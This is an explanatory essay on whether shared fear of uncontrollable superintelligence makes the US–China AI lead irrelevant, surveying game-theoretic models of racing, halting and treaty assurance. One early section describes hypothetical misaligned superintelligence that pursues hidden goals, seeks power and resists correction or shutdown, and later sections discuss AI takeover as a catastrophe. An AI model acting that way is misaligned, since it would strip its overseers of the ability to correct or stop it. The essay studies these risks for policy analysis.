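# Shared fear of uncontrollable superintelligence and the importance of the US–China AI gap

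## The argument that nobody can win a race to superintelligence

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than humans at almost all cognitive work. None exists yet, but many people in American politics and the AI industry describe the United States and China as racing to build one. They assume that whichever country builds it first will dominate the other. Some writers on AI governance reply that nobody can win this race, because nobody could control a superintelligence. If both governments came to believe that, neither would see any use in being ahead, and the size of the American lead would no longer affect whether they kept racing.

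In this debate, alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. Loss of control means that humans can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, with catastrophic results for everyone. The capability gap, or lead, is how far one state is ahead of the other on the way to superintelligence. A halt means that one or both states stop developing superintelligence, though work on weaker AI may continue.

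The US–China AI gap is hard to measure in late 2026. President Trump says the United States is "leading China, and all others". In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) place both countries at the forefront and point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles.

### The premises

Written out in steps, the argument runs:

1. A superintelligence would escape the control of whoever built it.
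2. The resulting disaster would strike both states, not only the builder.
3. The leaderships in Washington and Beijing both believe 1 and 2.
4. So arriving first is worth nothing to either state, and a lead gives neither a reason to continue.

Premises 1 and 2 are technical claims, and their truth doesn't depend on what politicians think. Premise 3 is about belief, and the argument needs it because governments act on what they believe. Two governments that feared superintelligence would have the same motive to halt whether or not their fear was justified, while two that wrongly dismissed the danger would see no motive to halt. Step 4, the conclusion, also requires the modest assumption that each state would rather live alongside the other than perish with it.

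Premise 2 could be false, though it is easy to overlook because loss of control is usually taken to include harm to everyone. If an escaped system mostly wrecked the country that built it, the rival might be content to let that happen. Rendall and colleagues think this unlikely, and hold that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of a superintelligence.

### Certain or merely likely

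In support of premise 1, Rendall and colleagues describe several ways alignment could fail. Designers may specify the wrong objective, and a capable system may follow it rather than the one they meant. Designers may also misjudge a system during training, which rewards its behaviour while the reasons for that behaviour stay largely hidden. Many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training, so the system could act quite differently once in use. Almost any goal is also easier to reach with more power and resources, and a system can't reach its goals if someone switches it off. A superintelligence might therefore resist correction even if it bore humans no ill will.

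Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hold the strong version of the argument, in which loss of control is almost certain. According to AI Frontiers' summary of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they think that developers grow AI systems more than they engineer them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs come out right, and the developers learn little about what drives the result. They compare this to evolution, which favoured humans who liked sweet food because sweetness went with energy. Those humans later invented sucralose, which is sweet but contains no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems with more power than they had in training to satisfy their own preferences in ways just as far from what the trainers wanted. They consider it an "easy call" that this would happen, but a "hard call" how. Their publisher,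 Penguin, describes superintelligence as "a global suicide bomb", which combines premises 1 and 2. They therefore favour an international policy, and Bateman and Soares (2025) discussed on a Carnegie Endowment podcast how the United States, China and other countries should band together to stop superintelligence.

In the weak version, loss of control is likely, or at least likely enough to govern policy. One sympathetic reviewer, in *Book Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, amends the book's title to "everyone (probably) dies". Rendall and colleagues write that none of their scenarios "is a foregone conclusion." A less sympathetic reviewer, in Lawfare, objects that the book leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

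The word "probably" matters because a state that sees some chance of keeping control of a superintelligence also sees some chance of winning, and so still has a reason to race.

### How a race might defeat itself

The best-known version of the argument, Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), takes no position in the dispute over how likely loss of control is. It grants the two assumptions behind the case for racing and examines what else they imply. The first is that superintelligence gives the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, enough to undermine even a rival's nuclear deterrent. The second is that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival.

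A system able to overwhelm the militaries of the great powers would be a mortal threat to its own builder if it stopped obeying. Trying to win the race would also make this loss of control more likely. A decisive advantage probably requires a very fast jump in capability, because a slow climb would give rivals time to catch up, steal the technology or attack. A fast jump leaves the least time to develop methods of control, and competition draws researchers away from that work and towards capability.

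Katzke and Futerman add two dangers that would exist even if the AI obeyed its operators. A rival that learned of the project might attack data centres and chip plants before it was finished. If the project succeeded, the few people in command of the system would have a decisive advantage over every other institution in their own country, including Congress and the courts. To benefit from winning the race, a state would have to avoid war, loss of control and this concentration of power. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the assumptions that motivate a race also make it self-defeating.

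The point about severity is solid if one grants the military assumption. The point about likelihood is weaker. It gives a reason to think control would be harder in exactly the scenarios where racing looks attractive, but it gives no figure for the likelihood, so it cannot establish premise 1. Katzke and Futerman do not need it to. *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the shorter version of their paper, argues that one can see that racing is dangerous without being certain that control is difficult.

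*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) concerns an earlier milestone than superintelligence, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. The paper lists five possible catastrophes, only one of which is a misaligned AGI seizing power. The others are deliberate misuse of an obedient system, preventive war, a build-up of disruptions that ends in social collapse, and a gradual handover of power to individually obedient systems. Solving alignment would prevent only the AGI takeover, so even a state that controlled its AGI might not be safe.

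They also doubt that the leader would gain dominance. Dominance may require a very large lead, say capability level 30 against a rival's level 15, and a rival could keep the lead small by stealing the model or sabotaging the project. This is a different reason for saying that nobody wins, and on this view the size of the gap matters because it determines whether the leader gains dominance.

Rendall and colleagues divide the dangers into three kinds: a rival may overtake the state that starts the race, the race may set off a war, and humans may lose control. A wide lead makes it less likely that a rival overtakes the leader. It may also make war more likely, because a state that fears permanent subordination has a motive to strike first. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt this, including that both countries have nuclear weapons and that policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence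 as science fiction. Only loss of control would harm both the winner and the loser, so the argument in the numbered premises relies on it alone.

### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known opposing case in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his series *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter abstracts, reproduced in BMann Consulting's *Situational Awareness*, he calls controlling much smarter systems "an unsolved technical problem" but also "a solvable problem", and warns that failure could easily be catastrophic. He therefore rejects premise 1, and without that premise, reaching superintelligence first is worth a great deal.

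Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War to illustrate how much a technological lead can matter. The American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology. It had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive, because automated researchers would compress decades of weapons development into a few years. If AI systems began to improve themselves rapidly, a lead of months might be enough. The winner could then disable the loser's nuclear forces, and a dictatorship that won could make its rule permanent.

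He thinks safety is a reason to want the lead. A state two years ahead could use part of its lead for safety, for instance by delaying six months at a critical moment to work on alignment. A state two months ahead could not do that without losing its lead. He regards a safety treaty as fanciful because, he says, if both governments took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it, they would also see that military and economic predominance was at stake.

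Rendall and colleagues answer that Aschenbrenner's plan depends on several things going right. China would have to refrain from preventive war while the United States pulled ahead, and then accept American terms or be disarmed without unacceptable losses. The United States would have to avoid becoming a dictatorship once it had a monopoly. The US government would also have to want a safety regime, and they see little sign that the Trump administration is concerned about alignment. These objections cast doubt on how likely a good outcome is, but they don't refute Aschenbrenner's central claim that a state has something to race for if it believes control is achievable.

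An example from Katzke and Futerman shows how much the argument depends on certainty that control would fail. Suppose the United States is about to build a superintelligence and thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling it, so building carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. If it holds off, it sees a 20% chance that China builds one instead, and it considers Chinese dominance at least as bad as losing control. If its priority is to avoid the worst case, it will build, because 10% is the smaller risk.

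If loss of control is certain, the probability of disaster is 100% if the United States builds superintelligence and 20% if it holds off, so it holds off. It would also hold off in the original example if it thought the chance of a Chinese project was 5% instead of 20%. The decision may change again if leaders consider human extinction much worse than defeat, as the physicist Arthur Compton did when he said he would rather accept Nazi slavery than risk ending mankind.

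### Two games

Game theorists have two standard models for choices like this. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by building, whatever the other side does, though both prefer a joint halt to a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use this model to represent the view of those who favour racing. Their players choose between racing and not racing to AGI, and building and halting are more extreme versions of those choices. In each cell, the first number is the payoff to the United States and the second is the payoff to China.

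| Prisoner's dilemma | China halts | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| **US halts** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US builds** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China halts, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by building and 3 by halting. If China builds, the United States gets 2 by building and 0 by halting. Building is therefore better for the United States whatever China does. China reasons the same way, so both build and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by halting.

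In a stag hunt, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma, each side prefers to halt if the other halts and to build if the other builds.

| Stag hunt | China halts | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| **US halts** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **US builds** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The outcome is now stable if both states halt or if both build. Which of these they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

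Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum turn the first table into the second in three steps. They first cut the payoff of a joint race from 2 to 1, because of the catastrophic risks. The game remains a prisoner's dilemma, since building alone still pays 4. Then they cut the payoff of building alone to 3, because dominance is doubtful. This ties it with the joint halt, but building is still never the worse choice. The game becomes a stag hunt only when they raise the payoff of the joint halt to 5, for the benefits of cooperation and deterrence. Premise 1 leads to a stag hunt more directly. If no builder can control a superintelligence, building alone brings ruin instead of a prize, so its payoff drops below that of a joint halt even without counting the benefits of cooperation.

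The payoffs also determine how much trust a halt requires. Let *p* be the chance that China halts. With the stag-hunt numbers, the United States can expect 5*p* from halting and 3*p* + (1 − *p*) from building, so halting is better once *p* exceeds one third. Katzke and Futerman's own numbers are 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 each for a race and 0 for restraint while the other races (reading the column player's payoff first, which fits their description). With those numbers, halting is better once *p* exceeds one ninth. This illustrates their claim that states can tolerate weaker verification as the gap in payoff between a joint halt and a race widens. Neither fraction is evidence of how much assurance a government would want, though. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against relying on anything but the order of their payoffs, which is enough to identify the game but not to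 calculate that assurance.

### Irrelevant to what?

Calling a lead "irrelevant" could mean three things. First, it might mean that a lead doesn't affect whether a joint halt serves each state. This is true under the strong version of the argument, because both the leader and the laggard face disaster if they build superintelligence and survive if they halt together. Under the weak version, a state that is far ahead may still prefer its chance of winning to a joint halt.

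It might also not affect how much assurance each state needs about the other. If any superintelligence would destroy everyone, a state gains nothing by building one even when it is sure that its rival will, so it can halt without any assurance. Once control looks possible, a state that halts alone risks its rival's dominance as well as a shared disaster. Each government will then want to know what the other is doing and how soon it could finish. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say whether a state should race against an opponent that is certain to race regardless, a situation they call unrealistic.

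A halt that allows weaker AI to continue needs a limit on capabilities. Freezing them at present levels would preserve the leader's advantage in everything below the limit, while a somewhat higher limit would let the other side catch up. Even if both governments agreed that superintelligence would kill everyone, they could still disagree about where to set the limit, who stops first and who inspects whose data centres.

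## Models of a single decision to build or halt

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum turned a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt by adjusting the payoffs one at a time. Other writers calculate the payoffs from the chance of loss of control, *q*, so they can work out how high *q* must be for a joint halt to be stable. In the simplest of these models, each government decides once whether to build or halt, without knowing the other's decision.

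### The point at which building alone stops paying

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, works with three amounts. *V* is what a state gains by winning the race with a superintelligence it controls. *L* is what it loses if the rival wins with a controlled one. *D* is the loss from "Doom", the post's name for a superintelligence escaping control, and both states suffer it whoever built the system. If neither builds, nothing happens and each gets 0. The post assumes that *L* equals *V* and that two builders have equal chances of winning. One state's payoffs are then:

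| | Rival halts | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **State halts** | 0 | −(1 − *q*)*L* − *qD* |
| **State builds** | (1 − *q*)*V* − *qD* | −*qD* |

When both build, the even chances of victory and defeat cancel out, leaving only the risk of doom. If its rival builds, a state does better by building too, as long as *q* is below 1. This doesn't increase the risk of doom, because the post assumes that the first superintelligence can stop any later one, so only the winner's system can cause doom.

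Against a rival that halts, the state compares 0 with (1 − *q*)*V* − *qD*. Building pays if (1 − *q*)*V* is larger than *qD*, and the two are equal at

*q* = *V* / (*V* + *D*)

The game is a prisoner's dilemma below this crossover and a stag hunt above it. The crossover is 50% if doom is as bad as victory is good, 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

The post is partly a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued that nuclear deterrence has no counterpart in AI. A state can build nuclear weapons without launching them, but in the safety advocates' view, building an uncontrollable AI is the same act as "firing" it. A state that holds back also has nothing to retaliate with once its rival succeeds. Ash concluded that mutual restraint can't work unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". He is right about retaliation, but the model doesn't depend on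 it, because the risk from its own system is what deters a lone builder. The threshold is 50% only for a state that considers doom just as bad as victory is good.

Neither *L* nor the lead appears in the formula, because the crossover depends on what a state gains by building after its rival has halted, and a lone builder wins however far behind it started. As the post notes in a footnote, fear of losing the race, however strong, therefore can't turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma.

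A lead matters below the crossover. With *V* = *L* = 1 and *D* = 9, a state with a 90% chance of winning prefers an open race to a joint halt if *q* is under about 8%, so it would refuse even a treaty that both sides were certain to obey. Between 8% and 10%, it would prefer a joint halt but would cheat on one. Above 10%, every state prefers a joint halt to a race, even a state that is sure to win, because a sure winner faces the same gamble as a lone builder and that gamble is no longer worth taking. A joint halt can therefore serve both states, whatever the lead, long before loss of control is certain.

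The 10% figure is only as reliable as the nine-to-one ratio behind it. One reader objected in a comment on the post that someone who values the whole long-run future might consider victory as good as doom is bad, and that for an individual leader, superintelligence could mean living more or less forever instead of dying of old age. The post's author replied that heads of AI companies might think this way but most people in government don't. If *V* were as large as *D*, the crossover would be back at 50%.

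Some models leave out *D*. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, because it treats defeat as an immediate danger and misalignment as a later one. Any state that pauses while its rival continues then loses security, so the model's assumptions make the race a prisoner's dilemma. Setting *D* = 0 in the LessWrong formula has the same effect, since it moves the crossover to 100%. *D* also drops out of the timing model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Waiting does not make a disaster less likely in that model, so the threshold for deploying AGI is the same however bad a disaster would be.

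### How much assurance a leader needs

A stag hunt can still end in a race. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* identifies verification and assurance as the hard part, and this is where the lead becomes relevant again. The following calculation extends the post's model and is not a published result.

Let *p* now be a state's chance of winning if both build (in the earlier examples it was the chance that China halts). The payoff when both build becomes (1 − *q*)(*pV* − (1 − *p*)*L*) − *qD*. Suppose the state thinks its rival will halt with probability *x*. If the rival does halt, halting rather than building saves the state *qD* − (1 − *q*)*V*, the net cost of a gamble that no longer pays. If the rival builds, halting costs the state (1 − *q*)*p*(*V* + *L*), because it has thrown away a chance *p* of turning a defeat into a victory. Halting is the better choice when *x* times the saving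 is larger than (1 − *x*) times the cost. The two are equal at the assurance threshold:

*x* = (1 − *q*)*p*(*V* + *L*) / [(1 − *q*)*p*(*V* + *L*) + *qD* − (1 − *q*)*V*]

With *V* = *L* = 1 and *D* = 9 again, the thresholds are:

| Chance of loss of control (*q*) | Leader (*p* = 0.9) | Even race (*p* = 0.5) | Laggard (*p* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| 20% | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
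| 50% | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 90% | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.002 |

At a 20% chance of losing control, the leader must be 59% confident that its rival will halt, while the laggard needs only 14% confidence. At a 90% chance, the leader needs only 2%, so almost any sign of restraint from its rival would be enough. The required odds are proportional to *p*, which makes the leader's nine times the laggard's in every row. That ratio holds right up to certain loss of control, but the lead stops mattering in practice as the risk rises because both requirements become very small.

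*L* had no effect on the crossover, but it has a large effect on the thresholds. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" if falling behind a rival seemed intolerable. They compare this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". If a government considers defeat as bad as doom, *L* is also 9. At *q* = 20%, this raises the leader's threshold from 0.59 to 0.88 and the laggard's from 0.14 to 0.44. Both would still honour a halt they trusted, but they would need much more convincing.

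The same payoffs suggest what terms each state could demand. At *q* = 20%, a race is worth −1.16 to the leader and −2.44 to the laggard. Both prefer a joint halt, which is worth 0, but the laggard gains about twice as much from it, so the leader can hold out for a better deal. At *q* = 90%, the race payoffs are −8.02 and −8.18, so the leader would lose almost as much as the laggard from a race and can hardly threaten to walk away from a deal.

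These thresholds apply when each side guesses once about its rival, but trust has a similar effect when each side can watch the other and stop at any time. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two equally matched firms whose progress risks a disaster that would end both their profits, and suggests that the model may also apply to the United States and China. If the risk is high relative to the profits from going further, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. But each suspects that its rival may be a "crazy type" that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, the firms may stop at once or race until disaster, and at high levels, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

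In the model, a firm that can quickly detect that its rival has stopped can wait for that confirmation before stopping itself. At intermediate levels of trust, better monitoring can therefore eliminate the equilibrium in which both firms stop early, and it restores it only once detection becomes fast enough.

### If the second system is dangerous too

In the LessWrong model, a state never gains by halting if it knows its rival will build. Halting leaves it worse off if *q* is below 1 and makes no difference if *q* is 1, since both choices then end in doom. This follows from the assumption that a second superintelligence adds no risk. The post's author agreed in a reply to a reader that this assumption was important. If the loser's system could also escape and cause doom, each state would halt above some level of *q*, whatever the other did.

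That level can be low. In the extreme case, both projects finish, each system has an independent chance *q* of escaping, and neither can contain the other. With the same values as before (*V* = *L* = 1, *D* = 9), an evenly matched state would halt unilaterally once *q* passed about 11%. The leader would do so at about 18%, and the laggard at the 10% crossover. At *q* = 20%, where the leader previously needed to be 59% sure that its rival would halt too, neither state would need any assurance. The true situation probably lies between the two cases, because a rival's project may never finish and the first system may be able to block the second. Assuming that the first superintelligence decides the outcome makes winning very valuable, and it also makes joining a race appear to add no risk.

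### A pause that leaves the prize in place

In the table of assurance thresholds, the leader is the harder state to persuade. A model from KU Leuven in Belgium gives the opposite result. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) let each state either race or pause, and ask how harmful an uncontrolled superintelligence must be before a state is better off pausing. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which in October 2025 published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

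Four quantities describe the situation:

- the capability gap, from zero upwards;
- the winner's advantage *W*, from 0 to 1, where a safe winner gets 1 and a safe loser gets 1 − *W*;
- the cost *C* of an uncontrolled superintelligence, in multiples of what a safe winner gets;
- technological uncertainty *σ*, which determines how reliably the stronger state wins.

A state that races and wins keeps control with probability *s*. The paper sets *s* at 0.85, which leaves a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on this scale. A state that pauses and wins runs no risk. Racing is faster, so a state that races while its rival pauses improves its chance of winning by an amount that depends on *B* = (1 − *s*)/*σ*.

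Let *r* be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. A state then prefers to pause in answer to a pause if

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − e^(−*B*))*r* / (1 − *s*) − 1

and to pause even in answer to racing if

*C* ≥ *sW*(e^*B* − 1)*r* / (1 − *s*) − 1

In the paper's harshest case the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and uncertainty is low (*σ* = 0.1), which makes *B* equal to 1.5. The two conditions shrink to *C* ≥ 5.18*r* − 1 and *C* ≥ 19.7*r* − 1. Putting in three different gaps gives the cost at which each state pauses:

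| | Even odds | 90–10 odds | Very large gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses if laggard pauses | 1.6 | any cost | any cost |
| Laggard pauses if leader pauses | 1.6 | 3.7 | 4.2 |
| Leader pauses even if laggard races | 8.9 | 1.0 | any cost |
| Laggard pauses even if leader races | 8.9 | 16.8 | 18.7 |

A joint pause is therefore stable at any US–China AI gap once the loss from a catastrophe is about 4.2 times the value of the prize. Once the loss reaches about 18.7 times that value, each state pauses whatever the other does.

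Roussel and colleagues sort situations into four "worlds". In Preemption, racing is the only stable outcome. Trust is a stag hunt, in which each side wants to pause only if the other does. In Subversion, the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it. In Safe Harmony, both find it rational to pause. At even odds, the Trust world spans costs from 1.6 to 8.9. At 90–10 odds, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does once the cost reaches about 1, and the laggard also pauses at 3.7, above which a joint pause is the only stable outcome. A clear lead makes the laggard harder to persuade to pause, but it also removes the problem of trust, because the laggard no longer has to wonder what the leader will do.

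The thresholds depend heavily on the assumptions. If a safe loser keeps 30% of what the winner gets (*W* = 0.7), they fall from 4.2 and 18.7 to 2.6 and 12.8. Doubling the uncertainty (*σ*) lowers them to 2.5 and 5.3. The paper attributes this second effect to doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in its equations one of the states always wins, so *σ* measures how far luck can overcome a lead.

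If the risk of catastrophe from racing rose to 50%, the joint pause would be stable at any gap once the cost reached about 1, but a state facing a much stronger rival that raced would pause only if the cost reached about 146. This is because more reckless racing is also faster in this model, so a state that pauses alone can do very little to stop its rival from winning and losing control. The threshold for pausing alone disappears only when racing is almost certain to end in disaster. The model therefore supports the strong version of the argument, but it gives a state little reason to halt alone when loss of control is merely likely.

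### Why the models disagree about who is harder to persuade

In the KU Leuven model, superintelligence still arrives if both states pause, and one of them still wins, but with no risk of losing control. A leader with a 90% chance of winning under a mutual pause could raise it to 98% by racing while the laggard paused. But 15% of its victories would then be catastrophes, so it would prefer to pause even if it considered catastrophe no worse than defeat. The laggard has a strong incentive to race, because racing while the leader paused would raise its chance of winning from 10% to 33%.

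In a halt where nobody builds, the leader gives up a 90% chance of victory and the laggard a 10% chance. The leader therefore needs more assurance, as in the extended LessWrong model.

The two results apply to different treaties. A moratorium that lasts until scientists know how to control superintelligence, after which the states resume from where they stopped, resembles the KU Leuven pause. It favors the leader, and the laggard has reason to see it as a way to make the leader's victory safe. An indefinite ban, or one that lets the laggard catch up before anyone resumes, requires the leader to give up more. If the United States is ahead, China may be harder to persuade to accept the first kind of treaty, and the United States may be harder to persuade to accept the second.

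The leader also pauses first in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a newer model in which two firms choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a steady rate. The danger depends only on how far the more advanced firm has moved ahead of safety, so a follower adds no risk until it catches up. In the "pacing" profile, the follower always races, while the leader advances a chosen distance beyond the safety threshold and then waits until either safety or its rival catches up. If disaster is unlikely enough, only racing is an equilibrium. At intermediate risk both racing and pacing can be equilibria, and at high risk racing is no longer one. The follower's behaviour fits the results of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), where players' unsafe choices depended more on their position in the race than on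 the level of risk.

### Restraint when AGI is certain to arrive

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that often advises the US government, published *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025). In its model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. The model does not include a lead for either country. Exactly one country will develop AGI, and it gets *A* while the other gets the smaller amount *B*. If either country accelerates, both also lose an amount *c*, which covers misuse and conflict between great powers as well as loss of control.

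If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. Against an accelerating rival, a country that stays at the baseline has a smaller chance, written *k* here. Its expected payoffs are:

| | Rival at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country at baseline** | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | *kA* + (1 − *k*)*B* − *c* |
| **Country accelerates** | (1 − *k*)*A* + *kB* − *c* | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* |

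Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *k*. That is worth (0.5 − *k*)(*A* − *B*), and it brings on the cost *c*. Mutual caution is therefore stable if

(0.5 − *k*)(*A* − *B*) < *c*

If the inequality is reversed, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose being first is worth 10, being second is worth 2, and a cautious country has a 20% chance of being first against an accelerating one (*k* = 0.2). Accelerating while the other country stays cautious raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 80%, a gain of 0.3 × 8 = 2.4, so mutual caution is stable if the shared cost is above 2.4. Since *k* can't be less than zero, a shared cost greater than half the difference in value between first and second place is always enough to make mutual caution stable.

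Mutual acceleration is also stable, however large *c* is. Once the rival has accelerated, both countries will incur *c* anyway, and a country that also accelerates at least improves its chance of being first. This matches the LessWrong result because in both cases joining the race adds no danger. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the two governments need a way to verify what the other is doing and common knowledge of the risks, meaning that each believes in them, knows that the other does, and so on.

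The model by Abraham and colleagues fits the question of a halt only loosely. Its baseline pace still leads to AGI, and an AGI built at that pace carries none of the cost *c*, so someone who thinks control is impossible at any speed would reject the set-up. The countries also have equal chances, identical payoffs and the same view of the dangers, whereas two real governments might hold different estimates of *q*. Abraham and colleagues say future work should add, among other things, unequal payoffs and differing perceptions.

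Their condition can account for a lead if 0.5 − *k* is replaced with how much accelerating alone would improve a given country's chances. Under the KU Leuven odds, the improvement is 32 percentage points for an evenly matched country, 23 for a laggard that starts at 10%, and 8 for a leader that starts at 90%. With the payoffs of 10 and 2, the shared cost would have to exceed 2.5 to restrain an evenly matched country, 1.9 to restrain the laggard and 0.6 to restrain the leader. Because caution would not stop AGI from arriving, the leader is again easier to persuade than the laggard, and a close race is the hardest case.

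*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, finds cooperation harder to reach. It begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation may become possible once the model includes existential and systemic risks that build up over time.

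Abraham and colleagues are more hopeful about repetition. In their second model, the countries choose a pace in each round and collect returns from ordinary AI until AGI arrives, which could happen in any round. If each country commits to one pace throughout, it stays cautious only if the returns from mutual caution make up for the chance it gives up of being first. If that chance is worth 2 more than the shared cost, and the probability of AGI arriving in each round is 10%, mutual caution must return about 0.22 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the probability is 50%, it must return 2 more, so an arrangement that held while AGI seemed distant could fail as AGI came closer.

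## Why a lead could still count when both sides are afraid

In the models where fear produces a halt, each government decides while its rival might still hold back. David Tan, a finance researcher at Macquarie University and the American University of the Middle East, models a later stage, when both governments are already racing and one is about to finish. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (December 2025, revised May 2026), he concludes that no shared disaster is terrible enough to stop them at that stage. If he is right, two governments could both dread a shared disaster and still care a great deal about who finishes first.

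### The timing game

Two equally capable states are developing AGI, by which Tan means a system that far surpasses humans in all economically relevant work. Such a system is close to a superintelligence. At each moment, either state can deploy its system or wait. The game ends when one state deploys and becomes the leader, leaving the other as the follower. Waiting gives time for safety research, so the chance π that the system is aligned rises with the delay. In the earlier models, this chance is 1 − *q*.

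An aligned AGI is worth *V*, of which the follower receives a share *S*. Deploying costs the leader *I*, and a misaligned AGI costs each state *D*. The expected payoffs are:

- leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

Tan assumes that the winner takes nearly everything, so *S* is close to zero. Suppose *S* = 0, *V* = 10, *I* = 1, *D* = 20 and π = 50%. The leader expects 5 − 10 − 1 = −6 and the follower expects −10. Deploying has a negative expected payoff, but following is worse by 4. If *D* doubles to 40, the payoffs fall to −16 and −20, but the difference is still 4. The expected cost of disaster, (1 − π)*D*, is the same for both states, so it cancels out of the difference between their payoffs. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

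Leading is better than following once *V* exceeds *I* / [(1 − 2*S*)π], which is 2 in this example. Deploying has a positive expected payoff only once *V* exceeds [*I* + (1 − π)*D*] / [(1 − *S*)π], which is 22. Tan calls the range between 2 and 22 the "suicide region", where states deploy even though they expect to lose by it. Doubling *D* raises the upper limit to 42 and leaves the lower limit unchanged. This is why he claims that a worse shared disaster widens the range of conditions in which states race at a loss.

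Tan thinks this explains why the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 while researchers were warning about extinction. The speedup is weak evidence for this explanation, because leaders who didn't believe the warnings would have done the same.

### If the rival waits too

The follower's payoff assumes that the rival deploys. Tan's comparison leaves out what a state gets if neither does.

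His own discussion of nuclear weapons shows how much this matters. He calculates how valuable a successful first strike would have to be for a state to launch one. This threshold rises with *D*, so the prospect of disaster does deter. With *S* = 0, the formula is the same as that for the upper limit of the suicide region. He gets it by assuming that a state that doesn't strike survives, and so receives about zero. A state that doesn't deploy AGI also survives if its rival doesn't deploy either.

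Tan's paper contains no table of the four possible outcomes, but his payoffs are enough to make one. If both states try to deploy and each has an even chance of being first, the example gives one state these payoffs:

| | Rival waits | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **State waits** | 0 | −10 |
| **State deploys** | −6 | −8 |

This case, like every other in the suicide region, is a stag hunt, because a state loses by deploying alone but loses more by falling behind a rival that deploys. In the example, waiting is the better choice if the state thinks there is at least a 25% chance that its rival will wait. If *D* is 40, an 11% chance is enough. A worse disaster makes a joint halt easier to trust, but it does not change the choice of a state that is sure its rival will deploy. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual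 restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state, and Tan's equations do not rule this out.

Tan says his game differs from the RAND model of Abraham and colleagues, which covers the period before the race begins, when countries can still choose to cooperate. In his game, the rival's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". The two models give the same result if the rival accelerates, because the shared cost drops out of the RAND model in that case too. Whether to take the rival's acceleration for granted depends on facts about Washington and Beijing that neither model can establish.

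Tan compares payoffs at a single moment, so he doesn't derive a harder version of the objection, in which safety research keeps raising π during a halt. In the example, deploying alone becomes profitable once π passes 70%. If each state expects the other to deploy then, each wants to deploy slightly earlier, and earlier still once it realises that the other is thinking the same way. The halt could unravel back to π = 10%, below which leading is no better than following. A moratorium that lasts "until AGI is safe" is vulnerable to this, but a ban between governments that expect never to control a superintelligence is not, because they don't expect deploying to become profitable.

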